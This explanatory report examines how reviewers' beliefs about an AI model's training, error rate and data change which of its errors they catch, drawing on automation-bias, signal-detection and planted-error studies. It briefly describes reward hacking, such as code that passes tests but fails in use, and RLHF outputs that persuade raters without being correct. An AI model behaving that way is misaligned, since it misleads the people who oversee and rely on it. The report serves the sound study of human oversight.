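# How reviewers' beliefs about a model's training change which errors they catch

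## What reviewers can know about a model's training, and how their error-catching is measured

Human reviewers are a common safeguard on AI systems. They read a system's output and can reject or correct it before anyone relies on it. Most already have an opinion of the system. They may have heard that it is nearly always right, or that it makes up sources. They may also know what data it was trained on, or have a view of what its developers rewarded it for. Researchers in several fields have asked whether such beliefs help or hinder people in catching a system's mistakes.

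In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines an analyst who receives a one-page brief drafted by a language model, with figures from three companies' filings. Two of the figures are wrong. An analyst who checks the draft against the filings finds both errors and finishes in thirty-four minutes, while one who reads the draft, likes it and passes it on finishes in six.

What the analyst believes about the model may affect which errors they catch. An analyst who has read that the model gets 99 figures in 100 right has a decent reason to stop at six minutes. One whose colleague has warned that the model misreads footnotes will check the footnotes, and may find the wrong figure there but miss the other one, in plain view in the revenue line. Both beliefs could be true of the model. Does holding either one lead the analyst to find more of the errors, and which ones?

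### What each stage of training leaves behind

A language model is a program that learns from examples to produce text, instead of following hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. The stages matter to a reviewer because they tend to leave different faults in the model.

In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, over weeks or months. The model learns patterns and a broad range of information, along with mistakes that were common in the text. It still writes fluently about topics where the text was sparse or out of date. The typical resulting error is a plausible falsehood, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist or a figure from last year's filing.

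In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen dataset to improve it in one domain. Reviewers can expect the model to reproduce faults in the examples and to learn wrong lessons from examples that are too similar. Bengio and colleagues describe a wrong lesson learned by a different kind of system. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

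Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding some outputs and penalising others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward outputs that people rate highly. An answer with an error that the raters miss gets the same reward as a correct one, and in one experiment such feedback made a system's answers more convincing to evaluators but no more correct. For mathematics and code, developers can reward outputs that a program can verify. This still allows reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what the developers wanted, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work in actual use.

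A reviewer can't tell from an error which training technique caused it. Developers alternate between these techniques, and any of them could have led to a wrong figure in the analyst's brief. Knowing how a model was trained can help a reviewer guess which faults are likely, but the reviewer still has to find them.

### What a reviewer may believe

The simplest belief is about how often the model errs, such as in one output in fifty or one in five. This can affect how much checking seems worthwhile and how readily the reviewer objects. A belief about where the model errs, such as in dates, footnotes or the security of its code, can affect where the reviewer looks.

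Beliefs about provenance, meaning who or what produced the work, are cruder. A grader who thinks a machine wrote an essay may know nothing about that machine's record and so relies on an opinion of machines in general. Beliefs about reward are the hardest to apply, because the reviewer has to work out from the reward what the errors would look like. A model trained to please its raters may give confident answers without good grounds, and one trained to pass tests may have learned to pass them without doing the task they were meant to check.

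*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on why people rely on machines, sorts the grounds of trust into three categories that fit these beliefs fairly well: performance (what the automation does, including how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). An error rate is information about performance, and what developers rewarded is information about purpose and, in part, process. Provenance is not a separate category, but Lee and See describe something like it among people, who trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, regardless of the individual.

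They also observe that people reason from a designer's intent to a mechanism, and from the mechanism to expected performance. Much can go wrong in these inferences. A reviewer may have accurate information about a model's reward and still guess poorly from it where the model makes errors.

### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It takes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when the analyst approves a revenue figure that the filing contradicts. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem that the machine did not flag, as when the analyst never asks about a lawsuit that the filing mentions but the draft leaves out. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its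 navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground.

Lowering trust does not by itself improve review, because a reviewer who distrusts a good system throws away correct work. Lee and See therefore use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They use the term functional specificity for trust that differs from one function of the system to another. Suppose a model is nearly perfect on revenue lines but gets every third footnote wrong. An analyst who trusts every figure at the model's average rate will trust the footnotes too much, even though that trust matches the model's overall accuracy. Full trust calibration would cover both how often the model is right and on which items.

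A questionnaire about trust measures an attitude rather than behaviour, so it cannot replace a count of the errors reviewers catch. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the scale's name.

### Counting catches with planted errors

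To measure how well reviewers catch errors, a researcher has to know how many errors there were, which is hard when the errors arise naturally. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) encountered this problem in *EduPanel*, while testing an AI system that scores teaching videos. The narration of one biology video put DNA replication at the wrong point in the cell cycle, and all 12 experts who rated the video unaided accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The AI system flagged the mistake, and without that flag the researchers might never have known about it.

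Researchers usually get around the problem by planting errors in advance and seeing who objects, as Dong and colleagues did. Their 12 experts, all with teaching experience, first rated 12 videos on ten dimensions, from 1 to 5. In a second round, they saw the AI system's score and reasons for each dimension, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. For up to three dimensions on each video, the researchers had replaced the AI's score with one at least two points away. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors. The researchers excluded planted scores where the right answer was unclear or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video, which left 26.

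The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, if strong or moderate disagreement counts as a catch, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They were also somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). They revised their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, but an expert who had scored the video correctly in the first round had nothing to revise. All the experts got the same warning, so the experiment shows how error-catching can be measured but not whether a different belief about the AI would have changed the results.

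Recent work on AI systems that review scientific papers illustrates two weaknesses of planted errors. First, the errors may not resemble real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to write contradictions into papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not flow from the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could notice the break in flow without seeing the contradiction. Second, a single paper may contain too many planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) limited this by spreading up to twelve errors over three copies of each paper, with at most four in each, and kept a clean fourth copy for counting false alarms.

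The clean copy is worth the trouble because it reveals false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30. The study did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have got full marks. Seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions like those discussed above, in which Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting something false.

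### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory can distinguish a reviewer who is good at spotting errors from one who is merely suspicious. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that a single number, x, can represent how wrong each output looks to the reviewer. The values of x for correct outputs form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those for wrong outputs form a bell curve of the same width centred on d′. The distance between the centres, d′, is the reviewer's sensitivity, and the larger it is, the less the curves overlap. The reviewer picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and objects to every output whose x lies above it. Lowering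 the criterion increases both catches and false alarms without changing the reviewer's sensitivity.

Researchers can calculate sensitivity (d′) as z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. The experts in Dong and colleagues' experiment had a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. This figure is rough because it pools twelve people.

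*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why both rates are necessary. In its experiment, five language models acted as overseers and audited restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The experiment varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checking. The share of errors caught barely changed, from 99.3% with no account of the checking to 100% with a detailed one, but the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

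Where should the cut-off lie? A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who minds a missed error exactly as much as a false alarm, should object whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. Let p be the share of outputs that the reviewer believes to be wrong. Before looking, the odds of an error are p/(1 − p). An impression of strength x multiplies those odds by e^(d′x − d′²/2), the ratio of the heights of the two curves at x. Setting the product equal to 1 and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

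x* = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ + d′/2

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the same rule without the last term, because it measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. Since the formula includes the belief p, two reviewers who are equally able to tell errors from correct outputs will object to different outputs if they hold different beliefs about the error rate, and each will be acting reasonably given their belief.

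This example uses invented numbers to show how much a reviewer's belief about the error rate can matter. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Three reviewers each have a sensitivity of 1.5 and differ only in the share of outputs they believe to be wrong.

| Believed share wrong | Cut-off | Errors caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 | Missed errors plus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
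| 5% | 2.71 | 23 | 3 | 180 |
| 20% (true) | 1.67 | 86 | 38 | 152 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 155 | 181 | 226 |

The reviewer with the true belief makes the fewest mistakes overall, but still misses 114 of the 200 errors. The reviewer who expects half the outputs to be wrong catches nearly twice as many errors, but makes more mistakes in total than the 200 that would result from approving all 1,000 outputs unread. Whether the true belief is the best one to hold therefore depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If a missed error is four times as bad, the right cut-off for a reviewer who correctly believes that 20% of outputs are wrong drops to 0.75, the same cut-off used by the reviewer who expects half to be wrong.

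Experiments with automated aids have found that an aid's stated reliability changes what operators detect. But if reviewers catch more errors after a warning, they may have become better at telling errors from correct work, or they may just be more willing to flag anything doubtful. Determining which happened requires measuring false alarms as well as errors caught.

### How belief changes where a reviewer looks

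The example above held sensitivity fixed, but in practice it depends on how long reviewers look and what they look at, and beliefs affect both. Lijo models checking as a search, using a formula from Koopman's 1946 work on search theory. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ). Each additional minute raises that chance by less than the one before.

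Lijo derives from this how long a reviewer should check: κ × ln(q/q₀) minutes, where q is the believed share of faulty drafts and q₀ is the share below which checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through, so q₀ is about 0.85%. A reviewer who correctly believes that one draft in five is faulty should then check for about 16 minutes, and will let an error through in 0.85% of drafts. A reviewer who believes that only one in twenty of the same drafts is faulty will stop after 9 minutes and let through four times as many errors.

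Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief than when it was given the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This is close to the test that matters, in which the experimenter sets the reviewer's belief and counts the errors it misses. But the reviewer was a language model with the costs written into its prompt, and people may not adjust their checking as closely to what they are told.

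Reviewers' beliefs about where a model errs affect how they divide their time. In another invented example, a reviewer has ten minutes to find 100 errors of two kinds, say wrong figures and wrong legal references. The reviewer has to search for each kind separately, and t minutes spent on one kind catch a share 1 − e^(−t/5) of those errors. Spending five minutes on each kind catches about 63 errors, however many there are of each.

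Now suppose someone tells the reviewer to expect wrong figures, and the reviewer spends eight of the ten minutes looking for them. The reviewer then catches 80% of the wrong figures and 33% of the wrong references, whereas an even split would catch 63% of both. The total rises to 75 if wrong figures make up 90% of the errors, but falls to 38 if they make up only 10%. The uneven split catches more errors than the even one only if wrong figures make up more than about 65% of the errors.

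So even a good tip makes the reviewer miss more errors of the other kind, and a bad tip loses 25 catches, while a good one gains 12. A reviewer who fully believed the 90% figure and wanted to catch the most errors would spend all ten minutes looking for wrong figures. That would catch 78 errors if the belief were true, and 9 if the proportions were reversed.

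## Operators told how often and why an automated aid fails

Psychologists gave people imperfect automated aids, and varied what those people knew about them, long before anyone reviewed a language model's work. Many of the aids answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph contains a soldier, so the researcher knows when an aid is wrong and can see whether the person goes along with it. The people in these studies are usually called operators, but like reviewers, they see the machine's answer and decide whether to accept it.

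### Knowing why an aid errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and used an automated aid to help decide whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

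The distrust may have to do with which errors people can recognise. A student who spots a soldier that the aid missed knows at once that the aid was wrong. When the aid reports a soldier and the student sees only bushes, the report looks like another mistake to the student, even though it may well be right.

Operators may excuse an aid's error once they know its cause. An unexplained error could mean almost anything about the aid, including that it is broken, so the operator has some reason to doubt all of its verdicts. If the operator learns that the aid looks for human shapes, and that the shadow of a tree sometimes has one, the error looks like a sensible method failing on a difficult slide, and the operator has less reason to doubt the aid's other verdicts. In Lee and See's terms, information about the aid's process has repaired trust that its performance had damaged.

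If shadows really cause the errors, the aid deserves more trust on slides without shadows than its average record suggests, but knowing the cause does not make the errors rarer. A hypothetical aid might be wrong on 20 of 100 slides, with 18 of those errors among the 30 slides that have deep shadows. An operator who searches those 30 slides carefully and accepts the aid's verdict on the rest could catch 18 of the 20 errors. An operator who concludes from the same explanation that the aid is basically sound, and accepts every verdict, misses all 20. The students relied more on aids that did not deserve it, which suggests that they took the explanation at least partly as a reason to excuse the errors.

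Some explanations of why an aid fails help operators make sense of errors only after they happen. For example, an operator told that an aid struggles with difficult pictures can attribute any error to difficulty, but can't predict which pictures the aid will get wrong.

This matters for language models because most beliefs about a model's training are explanations of its errors. Someone who knows that a model learned to write plausible text can explain why it invents citations, and may start checking them or may just find the inventions less alarming. The soldier studies did not involve language models, but they give reason not to assume that people who understand the cause of an error will be better at catching it.

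*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports how often people relied too much or too little on such an aid in a similar task. In the study, 91 students viewed 226 slides of the same terrain, with no aid or with one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of reliability, the students relied on the aid too much (misuse) more often than too little (disuse). The rates were 0.27 for misuse and 0.13 for disuse.

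An aid that is right on 75% of the slides gives about 57 wrong verdicts and 170 right ones. If each of those rates is a share of the occasions on which that mistake was possible, the students would accept about 15 of the wrong verdicts (misuse) and overrule about 22 of the right ones (disuse). They would therefore make more mistakes through disuse, even though they were more prone to misuse. Agreeing with a wrong verdict also doesn't always mean deferring to it, since a well-hidden soldier can fool the aid and the student independently.

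### Expecting a failure before seeing one

The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study learned about the aid partly by watching it fail. To isolate the effect of a belief, researchers have to vary what people expect while keeping what they experience the same. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, using a simulation of air traffic control where the task includes spotting conflicts between aircraft.

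Some participants worked without automation, and others had a system that detected and resolved conflicts for them. The system failed on one conflict. The researchers used instructions to set how reliable participants expected the system to be. This expected reliability either stayed constant or varied, and the failure came when it was either high or low. Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability.

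This experiment comes close to testing this report's question, because the researchers set participants' beliefs about the system's tested reliability, planted an error and recorded who caught it. The error was an omission, since the system gave no sign that anything was wrong. A single failure is also realistic, because operators of a reliable system may work for a long time without seeing it fail. But each participant had only one chance to catch the error, which isn't enough to calculate anyone's sensitivity. Participants who expected trouble may have watched the aircraft more closely, or they may have been quicker to treat a doubtful pair as a conflict.

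When operators expect an aid's reliability to vary, the instructions work like the tip about wrong figures in the earlier ten-minute example, except that operators become more vigilant during certain periods instead of about one kind of error. Telling them in which situations the aid fails gives them more detailed information of the same kind.

Bowden and colleagues also found that participants trusted the automation more the longer they had worked on the task before it failed, as one would expect. The automation reduced their workload, but they reported feeling less engaged. They also did no better on the tasks they still had to do by hand, so they do not seem to have used the spare capacity there.

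### When experience competes with the stated figure

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers studied what happens when the stated reliability of an automated system is false and people have time to find out. The system was right 75% of the time. They told some participants that it was right 90% of the time, some 75% and some 60%. The participants used the system while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four in another.

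At first, people expected the system to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those told it was 90% reliable no longer differed from the true figure, but those told 60% kept underestimating it until the end of both experiments. The groups still differed little in how they used the system, and use generally stayed level or rose with experience.

Arithmetic partly explains the difference between the two false statements. Ten errors in 40 attempts are about 40 times as likely from a system that is right 75% of the time as from one that is right 90% of the time, but only about 7 times as likely as from one that is right 60% of the time. A 15-point misstatement is thus easier to detect when it overstates the system's accuracy. Over four days, though, people should have seen enough to reject the low figure too, so they may also be slower to trust a machine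 they were told was unreliable.

Operators' use of the aid hardly changed, which is more surprising. The formula for the best cut-off predicts a large effect. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 who believes that 10% of outputs are wrong should catch 24% of the errors, and one who believes that 40% are wrong should catch 68%, with false alarms rising from 1% to 15%. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found no difference close to that size in behaviour. People can evidently believe that a system has a certain error rate, and report it when asked, without applying that belief when they decide whether to follow the system.

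Bowden and colleagues' instructions did change what people caught. A likely reason for the difference is how much experience people had with the system. When a system is wrong a quarter of the time, people can see how reliable it is within minutes and respond to that instead of the introduction. Bowden and colleagues' participants had seen no failures before the one being tested, so the instructions were their best guide.

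If that is right, a stated figure should matter most for systems that rarely fail. Suppose a reviewer hears that a model is right 999 times in 1,000, when it is really right 990 times. The reviewer has a better than one in three chance of seeing no errors in the first 100 outputs. That chance is higher if the reviewer misses some errors and counts those outputs as successes.

### The same figure as accuracy or as risk

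An AI's reliability can be stated as how often it is right or how often it is wrong. Either figure can be calculated from the other, so the choice between them should not matter. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether it does. They asked participants to classify fictitious tissue samples from patients who might have an invented disease. Depending on the instructions, a sample indicated the disease if it had more dark cells than light ones or more light cells than dark ones. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, and the AI's mistakes were noticeable and systematic. For some participants, the AI reported the disease in healthy patients, and for others it missed the disease in sick ones.

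In the first experiment, 64 people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 read that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 received no figure. All of them classified 60 samples with the AI's recommendations and then 25 without. The experiment included the unaided samples because Vicente and Matute had previously found that people who had used a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake after they stopped using it.

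People were less likely to follow wrong recommendations or adopt the AI's bias when the wording stressed the risk of error than when it stressed accuracy. Both groups should have believed that 20% of outputs were wrong (p in the formula for the cut-off), so the wording must have affected something else, perhaps how readily errors came to mind or how bad it seemed to miss one.

Earlier experiments give conflicting results on whether people respond differently to an aid when its accuracy is described as a success rate or an error rate. Vicente and Matute cite one in which describing an aid as 80% correct or 20% incorrect changed how people used it to find a letter among other letters. They also cite work by Kim and Song in which both wordings lowered trust and acceptance compared with giving no figure, with no difference between the two. That result suggests that whether people are given a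 figure may matter more than how it is worded. People who receive no information tend to expect too much of a machine. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* also makes this point in its review of research on operators.

Vicente and Matute's second experiment replaced the specific error rate with a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased. The 100 people who saw the warning acquired less bias than the 98 who did not. A warning can therefore provide some protection without giving an error rate.

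The third experiment showed that this protection was only partial. It compared 81 people who used the AI with a warning, 84 who used it without one, and 78 who read the warning but classified every sample alone. The warning helped somewhat, but warned people who used the AI still made more errors than those who worked without it, even though they could have seen each of the AI's mistakes for themselves.

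It made no significant difference whether the AI reported disease that was absent or missed disease that was present. That may not hold where the two mistakes need different checks. Someone using a sonar aid to look for mines can inspect each object the aid reports, but has to search the whole seabed for any mines it misses. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how an aid's errors divide between false alarms and misses, so *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of underwater mine detection, tested giving people the relative rates of both.

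### Reliable aids and reduced effort

Beliefs about reliability most directly change what people catch by changing how hard they look. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested for this effect with 181 professional recruiters in his 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter assessed applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. Some had a good AI, some a weaker one, and some none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, followed the AI's recommendations more, and were less accurate than those with the weaker one.

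Unsurprisingly, people look less carefully when they have a better AI, and this isn't necessarily a mistake. It is harder to explain why they end up less accurate. Under Lijo's formula, a reviewer of a more reliable model stops checking sooner, but the share of drafts that still contain an error stays the same.

Reviewers could let more errors through with a more accurate model if they check either all of a model's drafts or none. Suppose one model makes errors in 20% of its drafts, and a reviewer's checking reduces that to 0.85%. A second model makes errors in only 2% of its drafts, so the reviewer approves them unread. The share of drafts with an uncaught error is then 2% instead of 0.85%, even though the second model gets a tenth as many drafts wrong.

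Dell'Acqua's result is tentative. It comes from one experiment in a working paper, and more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Recruiters also had AIs of different quality, so their experience of the advice could have affected the result as well as their beliefs about it. The main outcome, overall accuracy, doesn't separate accepting wrong recommendations from rejecting right ones.

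Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people used an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time, and they knew which. With the more reliable aid, they decided faster and accepted more of the correct advice, but still rejected the same share of the wrong advice. This result is also unusual, because earlier experiments had usually found that people accept more wrong advice from a more reliable aid. It does show that people can review faster with a better aid without missing a larger share of its errors.

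In a 2026 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people judged whether statements were true with the help of an AI's predictions, which varied in confidence. People put in less effort when the AI was confident. Yet they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, so they didn't get the full benefit of its help.

Unlike a general reliability figure, an AI's confidence in a prediction applies to a single item, so a reviewer can use it to decide which outputs to skip. This is a sensible way to save effort if that confidence is a good guide, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy is to let the AI decide the confident cases alone and give people the uncertain ones. Reviewers are most likely to miss the errors the AI makes with high confidence, since they have the least reason to look at them and, under that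 policy, never see them.

### What a reliability figure can change

Suppose a group of reviewers catches 40% of a model's errors and raises false alarms on 10% of its correct outputs. Someone then tells them that the model is less reliable than they thought, and they catch 60%. If false alarms have risen to 22%, only their criterion has changed, and their sensitivity is still about 1.0. If false alarms are still at 10%, their sensitivity has risen to about 1.5.

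A reliability figure cannot directly raise people's sensitivity, their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, because "right 90% of the time" doesn't describe what a wrong answer looks like. This applies both to people watching aircraft and to people judging a language model's answers. The figure can make people readier to object, which moves the criterion, or make them look for longer, which may raise sensitivity. Most of the experiments above can't separate these two effects. The results for the fact-checkers and Dell'Acqua's recruiters are evidence of a change in effort, but a fall in the number of wrong recommendations that people follow, as in Vicente and Matute's first experiment, could come from either effect.

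A warning that a model is unreliable helps mainly with errors that reviewers can find by looking more closely. Vicente and Matute's participants could see the AI's mistakes if they looked at the cells, so paying more attention could help them. Studying the output for longer would have done little for the 12 experts in Dong and colleagues' study who accepted a wrong account of when DNA replicates, unless it led them to look up the answer. For errors like that, a reviewer who hears the warning can object more often, but will be guessing which outputs to object to.

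## Users told what data a model was trained on

Unlike a reliability figure, information about a model's training data could help reviewers predict what kinds of errors it makes. If a system that reads facial expressions learned mostly from photographs of white people, a reviewer might guess that it misreads Black people's expressions more often and check those readings first. The reviewer would have to notice what is odd about the data, work out which errors it would cause, and then find them. Most of the research covers the first two steps and measures people's opinions of the system, not how many of its errors they catch.

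### Good and bad labels

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a website called Emotion Reader AI. They said it was a system that had learned to classify facial expressions from nearly 10,000 images, which more than 500 volunteers had labelled with tags such as joy, anger or neutral. Such a system learns patterns that connect the images to the labels, so it learns wrong patterns if the labels are wrong. But the website used no AI, and the researchers had prepared its predictions.

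The experiment randomly varied three things. The first was who labelled the images. Some participants watched a video of a crowd worker doing this, some saw a labelling feature they couldn't use, and the rest labelled three images themselves, with or without the option to skip.

Everyone then saw a sample of happy and sad faces with their labels. All the labels were right for 219 people, and half the labels were wrong for 211. Participants rated the training data from 1 to 7 on how credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable it was.

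Next, some participants saw how the system classified two Black and two white faces. For 140 people, it classified all four correctly. For another 144, it classified both white faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly. The remaining 146 participants saw no predictions. All participants then answered questions about their trust in the system.

Accurate labels raised the perceived credibility of the data by 3.15 points, a very large effect. Who did the labelling made no significant difference. The optional version didn't work as intended, because 96% of the people who could have skipped the task thought they had to do it, and all of them did it.

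Chen and Sundar measured three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that the system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is a willingness to act on its advice. The table shows their estimates of cognitive trust, on a scale of 1 to 7, for people with a low, medium or high opinion of the training data.

| Predictions shown | Low opinion of data | Medium | High |
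|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| All four right | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Both Black faces wrong | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Opinions of the data made a difference of more than two points among people who saw no predictions, but almost no difference among those who saw the biased predictions. So a good opinion of the data did not lead people to excuse the errors, whereas an explanation had led the students looking for camouflaged soldiers to excuse errors.

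People who thought poorly of the data remained somewhat wary even after four correct predictions, which is reasonable. If half the happy faces and half the sad faces are mislabeled, the labels contain no information about which is which, and a system trained on them could only guess. It would still get all four faces right one time in 16.

### Which attitudes survived the biased predictions

The results were different for the other two kinds of trust. People who thought the data more credible reported a stronger bond with the system and more willingness to take its advice, even if they had seen the system misread both Black faces. For participants who had watched the crowd worker, Chen and Sundar estimate that good labels raised willingness by 2.32 points when no predictions followed and by 1.39 points when biased predictions followed. The effect of the labels did not differ significantly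 between the groups.

*Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, Penn State's announcement of the study, describes this result as showing that people's emotional connection to the system and desire to use it did not go down after they saw bias. The paper supports a narrower claim, that people's opinions of the data still predicted these attitudes after biased predictions. Both attitudes could have fallen by a point for everyone without changing that link. Across all participants, affective trust averaged 2.59 and behavioural trust 3.06, both below the scale's midpoint of 4.

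Chen and Sundar worry that the lasting link is a sign of automation bias, because people who have seen good data may follow a system they have just watched fail. But their participants never had to accept or reject a prediction. They measured "behavioural" trust with a questionnaire, and people don't always act on their answers.

Chen and Sundar's closest measure of errors caught was a check on their own materials, in which they asked participants whether the system was racially biased. The average answer was 4.07 out of 7 among people who had seen it get both Black faces wrong, and 1.70 among those who had seen it get everything right. The first group noticed something, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that the system was biased. They may have thought four faces were too few to judge by. Chen and Sundar do not compare the answers of people who had seen good labels with those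 of people who had seen bad ones, which would have tested more directly whether a belief about data changes what people notice.

The researchers also suggest that looking at the sample made people more vigilant about bias. Their experiment can't show this because all 430 participants saw a sample, leaving no comparison group. The researchers also randomised the labels but not people's opinions of the data. A naturally trusting person may rate both the data and the system highly, which would produce part of the link between the two ratings.

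### Noticing who is missing from the data

Accurate labels don't make a dataset representative. Every label could be right in a collection that contains no Black faces, and a system trained on it might still do badly on Black people. Someone who sees correct labels and concludes that the system will be fair has overlooked whether the dataset is representative.

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) tested whether laypeople notice such bias, using three experiments with 769 participants in total and 12 versions of a prototype. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the set-ups. In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces for both emotions. The third recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants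 and had five conditions: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white faces, all Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

In all three experiments, most participants reported noticing no bias. Participants generally began to notice it only when the system's predictions were biased, and then judged by the predictions and ignored the data. Black participants were more likely to suspect a problem, mainly when the unhappy faces were all Black.

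A reviewer who misses these patterns loses a useful clue, because the two kinds of skewed data should lead to different errors. Suppose that every happy face in the training data is white and every sad one is Black. A system could then classify every training example correctly using only skin colour. If that system were tested on 100 new faces, 25 for each combination of race and emotion, it would get the happy white and sad Black faces right and the other 50 wrong. A reviewer who understood this could find all the errors by checking the happy Black and sad white faces. A reviewer who had concluded only that the system is biased against Black people might check all the Black faces, find the 25 happy ones labelled sad, and miss the 25 sad white faces labelled happy.

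A real system would probably use expression as well as skin colour, so its errors would follow a less clear pattern. A system trained only on white faces has no false link between race and emotion to learn. Its errors would more likely fall on Black faces, whatever their expression, so checking all the Black faces would be the right plan.

The Black participants' reactions suggest that people notice an insulting portrayal more easily than a statistical pattern. A system trained on happy Black and sad white faces would learn the same shortcut in reverse and make just as many errors, yet that data seems to have raised less suspicion.

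Sundar thinks people failed to see the pattern even when it was "staring them in the face". That may be right, but people who did see it could have given the same answer. The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and someone who noticed that all the happy faces were white, but didn't realise that a system could learn from this, would have said yes. That person needs an explanation of how training works, while someone who never saw the pattern needs it pointed out.

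How the information is presented may also matter. Chen and Sundar cite a 2021 study by Anik and Bunt in which showing people the demographics of the training data helped them identify bias. People can read the imbalance directly from a written breakdown by race, but have to notice it themselves in a page of photographs. These experiments provide little evidence about professional auditors who can search a dataset.

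### Teaching people where models do worse

If people can't infer a model's errors from its training data, a short lesson might help. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 people interactive tutorials on fairness, bias in language models and whether a dataset represents the people it is meant to cover. They measured how well people learned these ideas, but not whether they then caught more errors.

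It is worth teaching users that models tend to do worse on data unlike their training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution data. A model's stated accuracy usually comes from a test on data similar to its training data, and may not hold elsewhere. This lesson is useful only if people apply it selectively. Suppose an AI trained to spot fake hotel reviews judges 90% of hotel reviews correctly but only 60% of restaurant reviews, while a person working alone judges 70% of either kind correctly. On 100 reviews of each kind, a person who always follows the AI gets 150 right. One who follows it on hotels and ignores it on restaurants gets 160. One who learns that AI can be unreliable, and so ignores it on everything, gets 140, which is 10 fewer than if they had never had the lesson and had always followed the AI.

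*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examines how teaching laypeople about machine learning affects their reliance on models. In a related experiment, reported in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice and highlights of the words behind it. Some participants also practised finding the AI's faults on eight examples. For each one, they decided whether the advice was right, corrected the highlights and received feedback.

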